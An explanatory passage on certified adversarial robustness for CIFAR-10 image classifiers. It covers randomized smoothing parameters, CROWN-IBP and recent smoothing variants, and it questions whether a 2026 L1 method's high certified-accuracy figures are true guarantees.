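Researchers still use the formula from 2019. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) applies it to CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, 10,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.1%, and counts a picture as certified if the guaranteed L2 radius is at least 0.25. The lower bound on $p$ only has to reach 84% for this, so the base classifier can be wrong on nearly one noisy copy in six. This radius covers L-infinity changes of only about one brightness step. For L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255, the paper trains a network with CROWN-IBP, which calculates lower bounds on the correct class's lead without random draws.

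Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. Shu and colleagues cite improved training methods and networks that remove noise from the picture before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes another approach and lets the noise variance differ between pictures. This needs additional theory because the original proof assumes equal noise around the clean and the attacked picture.

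For L1 attacks, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures than earlier work. The table compares them with Yang and colleagues' 2020 results on CIFAR-10. Stability training also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and noisy pictures.

| Method | L1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, 2020 | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% |
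| Uniform noise, 2020 | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% |
| Uniform noise with stability training, 2020 | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, 2026 | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |

The 2026 figures may not be the same kind of guarantee. The method speeds up certification almost tenfold by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network and fitting a simpler distribution to the outputs. Unless the certificate accounts for the errors in both approximations, it holds for the approximation but not necessarily for the network. This kind of calculation can also produce values of $p$ much closer to 1 than any practical number of draws could confirm, and the radius for Laplace noise grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. That could explain why certified accuracy falls so little between radii of 0.5 and 3.0.
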